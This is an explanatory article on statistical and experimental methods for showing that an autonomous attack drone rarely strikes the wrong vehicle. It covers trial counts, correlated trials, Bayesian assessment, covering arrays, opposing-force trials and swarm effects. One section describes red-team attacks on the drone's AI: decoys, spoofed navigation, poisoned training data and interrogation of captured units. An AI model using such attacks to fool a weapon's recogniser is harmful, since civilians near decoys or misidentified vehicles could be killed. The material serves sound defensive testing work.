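| Error rate to rule out | Trials, if none fails | Trials, if one fails |
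|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials without a failure. The number of trials also depends on the confidence level, and 95% is a convention. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher takes 4,603 trials without a failure at 99% confidence, but 693 at 50%. According to *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND study of self-driving cars, the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components.

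"95% confidence" usually means that software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It doesn't mean that this particular drone has a 95% chance of being good enough. If an army tests 20 designs that all attack 1 truck in 1,000, it should expect one of them to get through 2,995 encounters without a failure. The army would then be 95% confident in a drone that is no better than the other 19. To state the probability that the drone is good enough, someone also has to judge how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

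### One failure, and when to stop

A test can continue after one failure, but it needs more trials. The testers need the chance of zero or one failures to fall to 5%, so they solve (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05 for n. The answer is about 4.7/p trials, compared with 3/p if there are no failures. With two failures, it is about 6.3/p. These figures apply only if the team doesn't change the drone after a failure. If engineers change the software, the earlier trials tested a different version of the drone, and how much they still count is a separate problem.

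The team must also decide in advance what it will do if a trial fails. Suppose it plans 2,995 encounters, sees one failure, extends the test to 4,742, sees no more failures, and reports 95% confidence. A drone with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5.0% chance of getting through the first round without a failure, and a 2.6% chance of failing once in that round and then not at all in the extension. Its total chance of passing is therefore about 7.6%, rather than the 5% that 95% confidence allows, and that chance grows if the team is willing to extend the test again.

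A zero-failure rule can also reject good weapons. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, distinguishes the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad system, from the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good one. A drone that attacks 1 truck in 10,000 has a tenth of the error rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 encounters. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 58,000.

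Sequential testing limits both the risk of accepting a weapon that fails too often and the risk of rejecting a good one, and it usually takes fewer trials than a test of fixed length. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the standard version during the Second World War. The team picks an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. After every trial, it updates a score for how much more likely the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. It stops testing when the score strongly favors either rate.

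For the drone, let the good rate be 1 in 10,000, the bad rate 1 in 1,000, and both risks 5%. Each clean encounter lowers the score slightly, by about 0.0009, and each failure raises it by 2.3. The team accepts the drone when the score reaches −2.94 and rejects it at +2.94. In practice:

- with no failures, the team accepts the drone after 3,270 encounters;
- each failure postpones acceptance by about 2,560 encounters;
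- a second failure within roughly the first 1,850 encounters means rejection, as does a third within the first 4,400.

A fixed-length test with the same two risks would take about 6,300 encounters and allow two failures. The sequential test would take about 4,000 on average for a drone at the good rate, but the team would have to score each trial before deciding whether to fly another. That is awkward when hard cases take weeks to settle, and it gives scorers a strong reason to favor one verdict.

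### What counts as one trial

The table works for any kind of exposure, so a tester has to say what the trials were. Suppose the team flies 600 dry runs of half an hour, each past five non-targets, and the drone never commits to a wrongful attack. The same flights give three different bounds:

| Exposure | Clean exposures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 600 | 5 in 1,000 flights |
| Flight hour | 300 | 10 in 1,000 hours |
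| Non-target encounter | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 encounters |

The two bounds agree as long as operational flights resemble the test flights. But if the drone later searches beside a motorway and passes 50 trucks per flight, the bound per flight is still 0.5%, while the bound per encounter works out to nearly 5% per flight. For mistaken identity, the bound per encounter is usually better to report, because a commander can multiply it by the expected traffic.

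A rate per hour suits other failures, such as a navigation error that grows with time in the air. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest a rate per flight for aircraft flight controls, because dangerous failures of these controls are most likely at take-off and landing. In live-fire testing, the natural unit is a single firing.

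Counting every video frame as a trial would make the drone seem safer here too. At ten frames per second, the same flights would give a bound of about 1 wrongful attack in 3.6 million frames, even though the chance per flight could still be 5 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli convert in the other direction, from missions to inputs. If an aircraft system handles ten inputs per second and its probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion, it can fail on at most about 2.8 of every 10^15 inputs.

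### The drone's live firings and dry runs

Suppose the team also fires 40 armed drones at old tanks. Each one hits the tank it selected, and the damage stays within the predicted radius. The upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%, so the team still can't rule out a drone that goes astray in 1 attack in 14. Getting the bound down to 1% would use up 299 drones.

The 7% figure applies only to what happens after release. The evidence on decisions before release comes from the 600 dry runs. If all 3,000 encounters are independent, these runs put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of wrong decisions.

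The results for the five trucks on one run are probably not independent. The drone sees them all in the same sunlight, through the same mud on its lens and with the same software state, so if it misidentifies one, it is more likely to misidentify the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list similar reasons for failures to cluster. A self-driving car may enter conditions in which it makes several mistakes in a row, or one error may corrupt the software's internal state and cause others.

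Survey statisticians use the *design effect* to correct roughly for correlation between encounters in the same run. If each run has m encounters and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, the team divides the total number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A ρ of 0 means the encounters are independent, and a ρ of 1 means all encounters in a run turn out the same way. With five encounters per run and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 3,000 encounters then count as about 1,670, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.8 in 1,000. A drone with no failures in testing could therefore still cause about 18 unintended engagements over 10,000 encounters in use.

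This correction is somewhat cautious. Salako and Zhao use a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous trial failed. With a correlation of 0.2 between successive encounters, their model gives a bound of about 1.2 in 1,000 for the same dry runs. If all the encounters on a run always have the same outcome, both methods give a bound of 5 in 1,000.

Counting whole flights avoids the problem within runs, because 600 clean flights put an upper bound of 0.5% on the share of flights with a wrongful attack, however correlated the encounters in each flight are. The example drone destroys itself when it attacks, so it can make only one wrongful attack per flight. If the 10,000 encounters come in 2,000 flights just like the test runs, the upper bound is about 10 unintended engagements instead of 18. The bound of 18 fits a campaign in which each drone passes one truck.

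The flights may also not be independent. If the team used the same 12 trucks throughout, and the drone's errors depend entirely on what a truck looks like, then the test has a sample of 12. Twelve trucks without a failure are compatible with a drone that would attack 22% of the trucks on the road.

Testers can't tell how strong the correlation is from a record with no failures, because correlation shows up in how failures cluster. Suppose one drone makes independent mistakes with 1 truck in 1,000, and another makes mistakes with 5 in 1,000 but always with every truck on a run at once. Each has about a 5% chance of completing the 600 dry runs without a failure, and if it did, the testers couldn't tell from the outcomes which drone they had.

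If the drone never failed in the trials, the team would need other evidence of whether failures cluster. Earlier versions of the software may have failed often enough to show a pattern. The team can also fly deliberately difficult runs to provoke errors, or examine the scores the software gave each truck. If all the trucks on a hazy evening scored unusually close to the attack threshold, failures would probably cluster on hazy evenings too. Scores are indirect evidence, but they are available even when the drone never fails.

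### Error rates too low to test for

An ambitious test programme could demonstrate an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but some safety targets are far lower. For example, to be rated "improbable" per flight under the US military's hazard standard, the drone could make an error on no more than 1 truck in 50 million. Demonstrating that rate through dry runs would take 150 million encounters without an error, or 30 million runs, which would last about 820 years at 100 runs a day.

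Decades ago, software reliability researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result by a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failure. More generally, the chance of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s). An observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of running a billion more.

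Kalra and Paddock applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that they are better is harder. If their true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. If the rate is 5% lower, it would take 215 billion miles.

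But the same calculation gives manageable answers for more common events. If the limit is the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough, which the same fleet could drive in about a month. This matters for the drone because a dry run counts wrong decisions, which testers can observe without anyone dying. Whether testing alone can support the claim depends mostly on how low the acceptable rate is, and the US directive doesn't give one. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, similarly argues that putting a number on software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

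One shortcut is to calculate the system's error rate from the error rates of its parts, but the simple calculation works only if the parts' errors are independent. Suppose the drone attacks only if a camera and a heat sensor both identify armour, and each is wrong about 1 truck in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1 truck in a million. A few thousand encounters would then seem enough to show what should take 3 million.

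Testers can't simply multiply the error rates of the drone's two sensors, because the sensors may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that independence is itself a claim about very rare events, so verifying it takes as much testing as verifying the whole system. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each handled a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, a warm, boxy lorry under a tarpaulin could fool both of the drone's sensors. Two sensors are still likely to be better than one.

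The other shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. This works for modest targets, but further improvement takes increasingly more testing because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the estimated mean time between failures was 289 after 6,380 units of running time. It reached 1,054 after a total of 74,364 units, a less than fourfold gain for nearly twelve times the running time. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

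### What evidence from before the test can add

The testers have already seen the drone's design, its hazard log and its results on stored images, but the calculations so far ignore this knowledge. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock. It argues that nobody would build an autonomous vehicle without taking many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence people already had.

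Bayesian inference is the standard way to do this. An assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate before the test. After the test, the assessor raises the probabilities of rates that fit the results well and lowers the probabilities of rates that fit them poorly. Unlike the 95% bound, the answer is a probability that the drone is good enough, given the assessor's starting beliefs.

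The prior is hard to justify. Few people could defend a precise probability for every error rate between 0 and 1, and an optimistic prior could produce a dangerously optimistic answer. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor needs to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

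For the drone, suppose the assessor is 75% confident before the dry runs that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and has no further opinion. The army wants to know whether the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 25% just above 1 in 1,000. Putting that 25% on a much worse rate would actually help the drone's case, since a terrible drone would almost certainly have failed by now. The doubt does the most damage on a drone that is barely unacceptable. After n clean encounters, the confidence that the drone meets the limit is:

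0.75 × 0.9999^n / (0.75 × 0.9999^n + 0.25 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 95% after 2,050 encounters, about a third fewer than the 2,995 in the earlier table. The saving depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 or better | Clean encounters for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 95% confidence doesn't need the test at all. This is mathematically consistent, but approving a weapon without the test would be strange. The figures in the lower rows are reliable only if the assessor has good reasons for the prior.

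Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical that such reasons usually exist. One common argument is that the developer's earlier products were good. If n earlier products all met the standard, and the observer started with no opinion about the developer, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company with four successful drones, the chance for the fifth would be 5/6, or about 83%, which would cut the requirement to about 1,480 encounters. But this assumes that the fifth drone is like the other four, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. It also assumes that the first four are known to have had error rates below 1 in 10,000, and establishing that would have taken about 30,000 failure-free encounters for each.

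They find that a prior helps least where testing falls furthest short of the requirement. If a system must have an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and the team can test it for only a thousand, the observer must more or less believe before testing that the system meets that requirement. For the drone, a prior could reasonably save a team a thousand of the three thousand encounters, but it could not replace the 150 million encounters.

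The prior must also come from evidence that isn't counted again in the test. If the assessor based the 75% partly on the first 200 dry runs, those runs can't also count toward the 2,050.

### Bayesian methods that allow for doubt about independence

The calculation for the drone still assumes independent encounters. Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who aren't sure of that. In their examples, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that successive trials are positively correlated, so that successes and failures tend to come in runs. As trials without a failure accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the software rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

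A long run of trials without a failure may mean that the software is very good, or that the trials are so closely correlated that mediocre software passes all of them. If the trials are perfectly correlated, software with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are. Its chance would fall with each added trial if the trials were independent. A long enough run should therefore lead the assessor to suspect that the trials are too easy or that the scorers are missing failures.

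In practice, this result is best used as a check. The fall to zero comes from a worst-case prior that puts some weight on perfect correlation, which a test team may have good reason to rule out. For example, if the drone correctly leaves alone a wide variety of trucks that fooled earlier versions, the trials can't all be equally easy. But a team relying on 3,000 encounters should still work out how much doubt about independence it would take to undermine its conclusion.

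Salako and Zhao's companion paper adds that a few failures can sometimes leave an assessor more confident than none. Isolated failures, each followed by a long run of successes, are evidence against strong clustering, which a record without failures can't provide. Each failure still makes the test considerably longer. Their exception is software simple enough to contain no faults, such as some reactor protection systems, for which confidence levels off instead of collapsing. They don't extend this exception to self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning. The drone's vehicle recogniser does too, so the exception doesn't cover it either.

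A commander may care less about the underlying error rate than about whether the next operation will be free of errors. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability, consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs, that software will handle a given number of future tasks without failing. If the assessor who started 75% confident in an error rate of 1 in 10,000 or better sees the drone pass 3,000 independent encounters, their formula gives at least an 88% chance that it will also pass the next 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion would put that chance at 75%.

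The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. For the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, it places the doubt just above that rate. For the claim that the next 1,000 encounters will pass without a failure, it places the doubt at about 1 in 2,400, which is high enough to put the operation at risk but low enough that the system could have passed the test. Salako and Muhammad conclude that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. An assessor therefore can't use the same pessimistic prior for every claim.

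*CUBICS* (2026) presents a Bayesian method for safety-related machine-learning components that estimates a separate failure probability for each type of situation, rather than a single error rate for the system. If 2,700 of the drone's 3,000 encounters without a failure took place in daylight and 300 at dusk, the 95% upper bounds on the failure rate would be about 1 in 900 in daylight and 1 in 100 at dusk. The pooled bound of 1 in 1,000 would mislead a commander planning an attack at dusk, because the team has much less evidence about those conditions.

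Operational use can also supply some of the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method that Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving vehicles. The operator starts with a small deployment, so that little harm is likely while confidence is low, and expands it as failure-free operation accumulates. An army could do the same by first allowing the drone only over areas with almost no civilian traffic. However, the method depends on someone noticing the failures. When a car hits a pedestrian, there is usually a police report. When a drone burns out a truck behind enemy lines, the only record may be the drone's own log of a destroyed armoured vehicle, which the assessor would count as a success.

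## Choosing the test conditions

Suppose the test team parks a lorry in a field and flies the example drone past it 1,000 times, always at noon in clear weather, and the drone never attacks. If the drone always treats the same lorry the same way, the last 999 passes added no information. A drone that would attack 95% of the lorries on the road would then have a 1 in 20 chance of passing this test.

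Repeating a trial under the same conditions shows how much the drone's behaviour varies when nothing around it changes, and a drone that makes different decisions on two nearly identical passes has a problem. But the Department of Defense advises testers that repeating one condition doesn't characterise a system, and that they learn more by spreading trials over the conditions it may operate in. The drone's software has to handle the sun's glare without a pilot who would take a second look, so the sun's position becomes a condition to test.

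### Listing the factors and combining them

A *factor* is anything that varies between missions and might change the weapon's decisions, and the values that testers try are its *levels*. The Department of Defense lists dozens of factors for autonomous systems, including humidity, sun angle, snow, wildlife, bystanders and enemy actions. It estimates that the possible combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. A much shorter list for the drone might be:

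| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | noon, dusk, night |
| Terrain | fields, village, woodland |
| Weather | clear, rain, haze |
| Ground | dry, muddy, snow-covered |
| Target | tank, troop carrier, self-propelled gun |
| Concealment | none, branches, camouflage net |
| Non-target | truck, tractor, friendly armour |
| Traffic | light, moderate, heavy |
| Satellite navigation | normal, jammed, spoofed |
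| Radio link | working, intermittent, lost |

Ten factors with three levels each make 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Flying each once would take about 19 months at 100 flights a day. Even these combinations are coarse, since a single level such as "rain" covers everything from drizzle to a cloudburst.

A *covering array* is a much smaller set of trials in which every level of each factor meets every level of every other factor at least once. The drone's light, terrain, weather and non-targets have 81 combinations, but nine flights cover all the pairs:

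| Flight | Light | Terrain | Weather | Non-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | noon | fields | clear | truck |
| 2 | noon | village | rain | tractor |
| 3 | noon | woodland | haze | friendly armour |
| 4 | dusk | fields | rain | friendly armour |
| 5 | dusk | village | haze | truck |
| 6 | dusk | woodland | clear | tractor |
| 7 | night | fields | haze | tractor |
| 8 | night | village | clear | friendly armour |
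| 9 | night | woodland | rain | truck |

The full list of ten factors has 405 pairs of levels, and the smallest number of flights that can cover them all is between 13 and 15. Both limits follow from results for three-level factors. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) shows that no 12-run array covers every pair for eight or more factors, so ten factors need at least 13 runs. The paper also gives a 45-run array that covers every *triple* of levels for twelve factors. For any one factor in that array, at least one of its three levels appears in 15 runs or fewer, and those runs must cover every pair of levels for the remaining eleven factors, so 15 runs are enough for ten. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the smallest possible size of a covering array is generally unknown.

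### What pairwise coverage misses

None of the nine flights includes a truck at dusk in the rain, although flight 4 combines dusk and rain, flight 5 combines dusk and a truck, and flight 9 combines rain and a truck. Ten factors have 3,240 three-way combinations like this. Each flight covers 120 of them, so 15 flights cover at most 1,800 and leave at least 44% untested.

With the arrays of Colbourn and colleagues, a team needs at most 45 flights to cover every triple of levels and at most 183 to cover every set of four. A team that can fly only about 15 times could instead cut each factor to two levels. An earlier survey by Colbourn gives an array that covers every triple of levels for ten two-level factors in 13 flights. The team would lose the middle levels, so the drone might fly at noon and at night but never at dusk.

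How much the missing combinations matter depends on the fault. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two parameters caused most software failures, and all or nearly all failures involved between one and six. In a NASA database application, two-way combinations were enough to trigger 93% of the failures, and three-way combinations 98%. The drone's ordinary code may well fail in the same way. If the drone loses track of its search boundary whenever the radio link drops while satellite navigation is jammed, one flight with both conditions will probably reveal the fault.

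The perception model is less likely to fit this pattern. Its errors can depend on details that the test plan doesn't list as factors, such as the colour of a tarpaulin, so the drone may attack some trucks and not others in conditions that the plan treats as identical. Suppose the drone attacks half the trucks it meets at dusk in haze. If the encounters are independent, one flight past five trucks in those conditions has a 97% chance of exposing the problem. If the drone attacks only 1 truck in 100, the chance falls to 5%. Fifteen flights can therefore uncover severe weaknesses, but they provide poor evidence about rare errors.

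When a fault appears every time its triggering conditions occur, the array also helps to locate the cause. Suppose only flight 4 goes wrong. Dusk alone can't be the cause, because flights 5 and 6 were also at dusk and went well, and the same reasoning rules out each of the other three levels. If two factors are enough to cause the fault, the cause must be one of the six pairs of levels on flight 4. Four more flights, each repeating flight 4 with one factor changed, would usually identify the pair, because the fault should disappear only when the changed factor is one of the two responsible.

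Weather complicates the test plan because a team can jam the radio link at any time but has to wait for haze. If every haze flight is on the same morning, the effect of anything else unusual that morning, such as a badly focused camera, will look like an effect of haze. The team should fly on several hazy mornings and randomize the order of the conditions it can control.

Not every trial will follow an array, because troops in an exercise drive where they need to. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a NIST report, shows how to measure the share of pairs, triples or larger combinations of conditions that an existing set of tests covers. The drone's team could measure this for its 600 dry runs and fly the missing pairs next. As a related check, the Department of Defense suggests comparing the combinations of features in a test dataset with those in the real operating environment.

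Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research body, doubt that designed experiments can guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system. They point out that its decisions also depend on its memory, its mission and its internal picture of the world, and that a small change in the inputs can cause a large change in the decision. They are right that there is no guarantee. A team that has covered all 405 pairs still can't claim to know what the drone will do in all 59,049 combinations. But an array is a far better way to use 15 flights than repeating one of them.

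### Finding faults and estimating a rate

A team looking for faults should fly tests in conditions where it expects problems. The Department of Defense recommends saving the expensive, realistic tests for the most informative conditions, because a test that the software is already known to fail, or to pass easily, yields little evidence. One way to find informative cases is differential testing, which the Department defines as comparing the outputs of similar implementations and treating disagreements as signs of a fault. For example, the team could run two versions of the vehicle recogniser on 1,000 hours of road footage and have people check only the vehicles on which the versions disagree. The team would then use similar vehicles in tests on the range.

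The failure rate in such tests is not the rate to expect in use. To estimate that, the team needs an *operational profile*, which states how often each condition will occur on real missions. It can then weight the results:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here w is each condition's share of real encounters and p is the failure rate measured in it. Suppose the team divides 3,000 encounters with non-targets equally among three conditions:

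| Condition | Share of real encounters | Test encounters | Wrongful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Daylight with rain or haze | 15% | 1,000 | 2 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Dusk or night | 5% | 1,000 | 20 | 20 in 1,000 |

Dividing 23 wrongful attacks by 3,000 encounters gives 7.7 in 1,000, which is much too high because a third of the test took place at dusk or night. Weighting the rows gives 0.8 + 0.3 + 1.0, or 2.1 in 1,000.

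Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from clear daylight, the easiest condition. It accounts for 80% of real encounters, and a single wrongful attack in the clear-daylight tests is compatible with a true rate there of up to 4.7 in 1,000. If the team only wanted a precise overall rate, it would do best to move about 950 test encounters from the other two conditions into clear daylight. But those encounters would then be less likely to reveal faults, so a programme that uses the same flights to estimate the rate and to find faults will do each somewhat less well.

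Weighted results can also mislead if the mix of conditions changes. If the enemy learns to move its armour after sunset, commanders will launch the drone after sunset too. If half the encounters then happen at dusk or night, 40% in clear daylight and 10% in rain or haze, the expected rate rises to 10.6 in 1,000, five times the original estimate. If the test report gives the rate for each condition separately, commanders can apply their own weights.

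Weighting the results cannot make up for a condition the team never tested. If 3% of real encounters happen in snow and the team has no results from snow, those encounters could add anything from 0 to 30 wrongful attacks per 1,000 encounters overall.

The vehicles within each condition must also be typical of that condition. If the team picked its dusk trucks because they had fooled earlier versions of the software, 20 in 1,000 isn't the rate for ordinary trucks at dusk, and weighting dusk correctly won't fix the error. Cases the team found by searching for failures belong in the fault log and should stay out of the estimate.

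Sparrow and colleagues go further and argue that statistical sampling won't work for autonomous systems, because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown even without an enemy. Their claim seems too strong for traffic and weather, since an army can count trucks in reconnaissance footage and look up how often a region has fog. The claim is more convincing for finer details, such as which vehicles will be half hidden behind which walls, or in what order the drone will meet them. A cautious team would calculate the rate under several plausible profiles and report the whole range.

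### When targets are scarce

The profile should also state how many targets there will be, because even a drone that is rarely wrong about trucks can attack more trucks than tanks. The drone that attacks 95% of armour and 1 truck in 1,000 already made about a third of its attacks on trucks when the area held 10 armoured vehicles and 5,000 trucks. Suppose the enemy now withdraws most of its armour, and over a month 100 of these drones pass 5,000 trucks but only 2 armoured vehicles. On average, they attack:

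- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 armoured vehicles
- 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 trucks

About 72% of the attacks are against trucks. Most attacks are mistakes when there are more than 950 trucks per armoured vehicle (0.95 divided by 0.001). The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 also had far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles around them.

The ratio gets worse as the drones destroy tanks, because later drones have fewer left to find, and a drone that finds nothing keeps searching and passes more trucks. The stricter attack threshold from the earlier example, which catches 60% of armour and wrongly attacks 1 truck in 10,000, would produce 1.2 attacks on armour and 0.5 on trucks in the same month. That is a clear improvement, though about 29% of attacks would still be mistakes. Commanders can often do more by launching only when reconnaissance has recently found armour in the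 area. This raises the share of targets among the vehicles the drones encounter and requires no change to the software.

### Conditions unlike the training data

The Department of Defense gives the example of a self-driving vehicle whose vision software might make it stop at anything of a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The vehicle would do well on any test route where only stop signs are that colour. The drone's recogniser might similarly have learned from footage of a desert range that a tank is a dark block on pale ground. That rule would work tolerably until it snowed, when parked trucks would also fit it.

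To measure such a drop, the team can change one condition and keep the rest the same. It might fly past the same trucks, on the same routes and at the same hour, before and after snow. Suppose the error rate rises from 1 truck in 1,000 to 1 in 50. On a flight past 50 trucks, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would go from about 5% to 64%. The comparison also shows that snow is responsible. A lower overall score on a mixed set of images would not show the cause.

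The team could also sort test images by how much they resemble the training images and plot the error rate for each group. A rate that climbs steeply as the images become less familiar is a warning, even if the average is low. The Department of Defense manual sets no limit on how much worse a model may do on unfamiliar images. The simplest response is to remove conditions with unacceptable error rates from the operating envelope.

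Some developers may prefer to have the drone detect unfamiliar scenes and hold its fire. This safeguard is sensible but needs its own tests, because a model can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data. It also can't replace better data, which are scarce for the vehicles that matter most. The Department of Defense acknowledges that large, representative samples are especially hard to obtain for combat against foreign forces. For example, an army might own two captured enemy tanks of one type and have no pictures of either in winter paint.

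### Trials against an opposing force

Besides conditions such as snow, the drone will face an enemy who tries to fool it. For these trials, the army assigns a group of soldiers and engineers to defeat the weapon and gives them vehicles, materials and time to experiment. They might set out decoys, disguise the tanks, spoof the drone's satellite navigation, or tamper with an isolated copy of the training data to see whether the developer's checks catch it.

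The Department of Defense also requires testers to consider interrogation, which means querying an AI system to obtain information from it. An enemy who recovered a working drone could do this without time pressure.

An attack on a decoy is arguably an unintended engagement, because a commander who wants tanks destroyed doesn't intend to attack a plywood one. In an empty field the attack wastes a drone and harms nobody, but beside an occupied farmhouse it could kill a family. Scorers should count attacks on decoys separately from attacks on civilian vehicles, and record what was near each decoy.

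A drone has no fixed failure probability against an enemy who adapts. Suppose the enemy has ten ways of disguising its vehicles and disrupting the drone. Against nine of them, the drone wrongly attacks 1 truck in 1,000. Against the tenth, it wrongly attacks 1 in 10. If the enemy picks among them at random, the average rate is about 1.1%. Once the enemy notices which one works and uses only that, the rate rises to 10%. If the developer then fixes the weakness, the rate falls until the enemy finds another. At each stage, the rate depends on what the enemy knows.

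This undermines the bound from a clean record, which assumes that future encounters resemble the tested ones. If the opposing force never tried the tenth method, three thousand encounters without a wrongful attack are no evidence about it. A scripted opposing force has the same weakness, because it only adds another level to the list of factors. The team should let the opposing force watch the results, change its methods between flights and earn some credit for beating the drone.

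The report on these trials should say what the opposing force knew, how long it had, what it tried and how soon it first succeeded. It would help to repeat the trials with groups that know different amounts about the drone. One group might have seen it only in flight, another might have wreckage, and a third a working copy of the software. If the third group finds a reliable trick in two days and the first finds none in a month, the drone may be safe to use early in a war but much less safe after the enemy has captured a few.

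### Several systems operating together

Drones that work correctly alone can still cause an unintended engagement together. Suppose two drones each score the same civilian truck at 0.88, below the attack threshold of 0.90, so neither would attack by itself. They share their sightings, and the software combines the scores as if they were independent probabilities, starting from even odds. The combined score is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98, and one of the drones attacks. The scores weren't independent, because both drones saw the same truck in the same bad light and used the same model.

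Problems can also arise without any communication between drones. For example, two drones select the same tank and the first destroys it. By the time the second dives, people have gathered around the wreck to pull out the crew. Each drone chose a valid target, and testing one drone at a time would never have produced the problem.

The Department of Defense considers integration testing necessary but not sufficient to detect every behaviour of this kind, and wants testers to examine interactions at several levels of integration. Testing every grouping is impractical, since 20 drones form 190 pairs, but the team can treat the number of drones as a factor and fly with one, two and ten. It can also record the messages between drones, then replay one drone's flight with the messages removed. If the drone attacks a truck in the original flight but not in the replay, the shared data caused the error.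 Weapons from different makers need the same tests together, because each may have passed its own tests without the other present.

Identical drones also tend to fail at the same time. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to have the same failure modes, so a whole force could fail at once. Suppose an army launches 20 drones a day and each passes 50 trucks. If every truck independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attacked, the drones will wrongly attack an average of one truck a day.

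Now suppose the drones attack trucks only on hazy days, which are one day in 50, and on those days they attack 1 truck in 20. The average error rate per truck is still 1 in 1,000. But the drones make no mistakes on 49 days, and then about 18 of the 20 each attack a truck on the same day. The total over the 50 days is 18 instead of 49, because each drone can attack only once. But the commander may learn of the 18 mistakes only after they have all happened, too late to stop after the first. A team that tests one drone at a time on 49 clear days would see no mistakes.

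## What simulation can add to live trials

A test team can simulate a hazy day instead of waiting for one. It can also fly 20 simulated drones over a crowded market without endangering anyone, or repeat the same minute of flight 10,000 times with the sun in a different place each time. How reliable the results are depends on how closely the simulation matches what the real drone would have seen and done, and the team needs live trials to measure that.

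### From software to mixed exercises

The cheapest form of simulation runs the drone's software on ordinary computers. A graphics program draws the scene from the drone's position, the perception model classifies the vehicles in it, and the software steers the simulated drone, which changes the next image. If each encounter takes a minute and 500 computers share the work, a million encounters take about 33 hours.

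In another form of simulation, the team feeds footage from an old dry run to a new version of the software. The images are real, but if the new version would have turned left where the old one flew straight on, the footage doesn't show what the camera would have seen. Some newer simulators rebuild the scene from the recording and draw the missing views.

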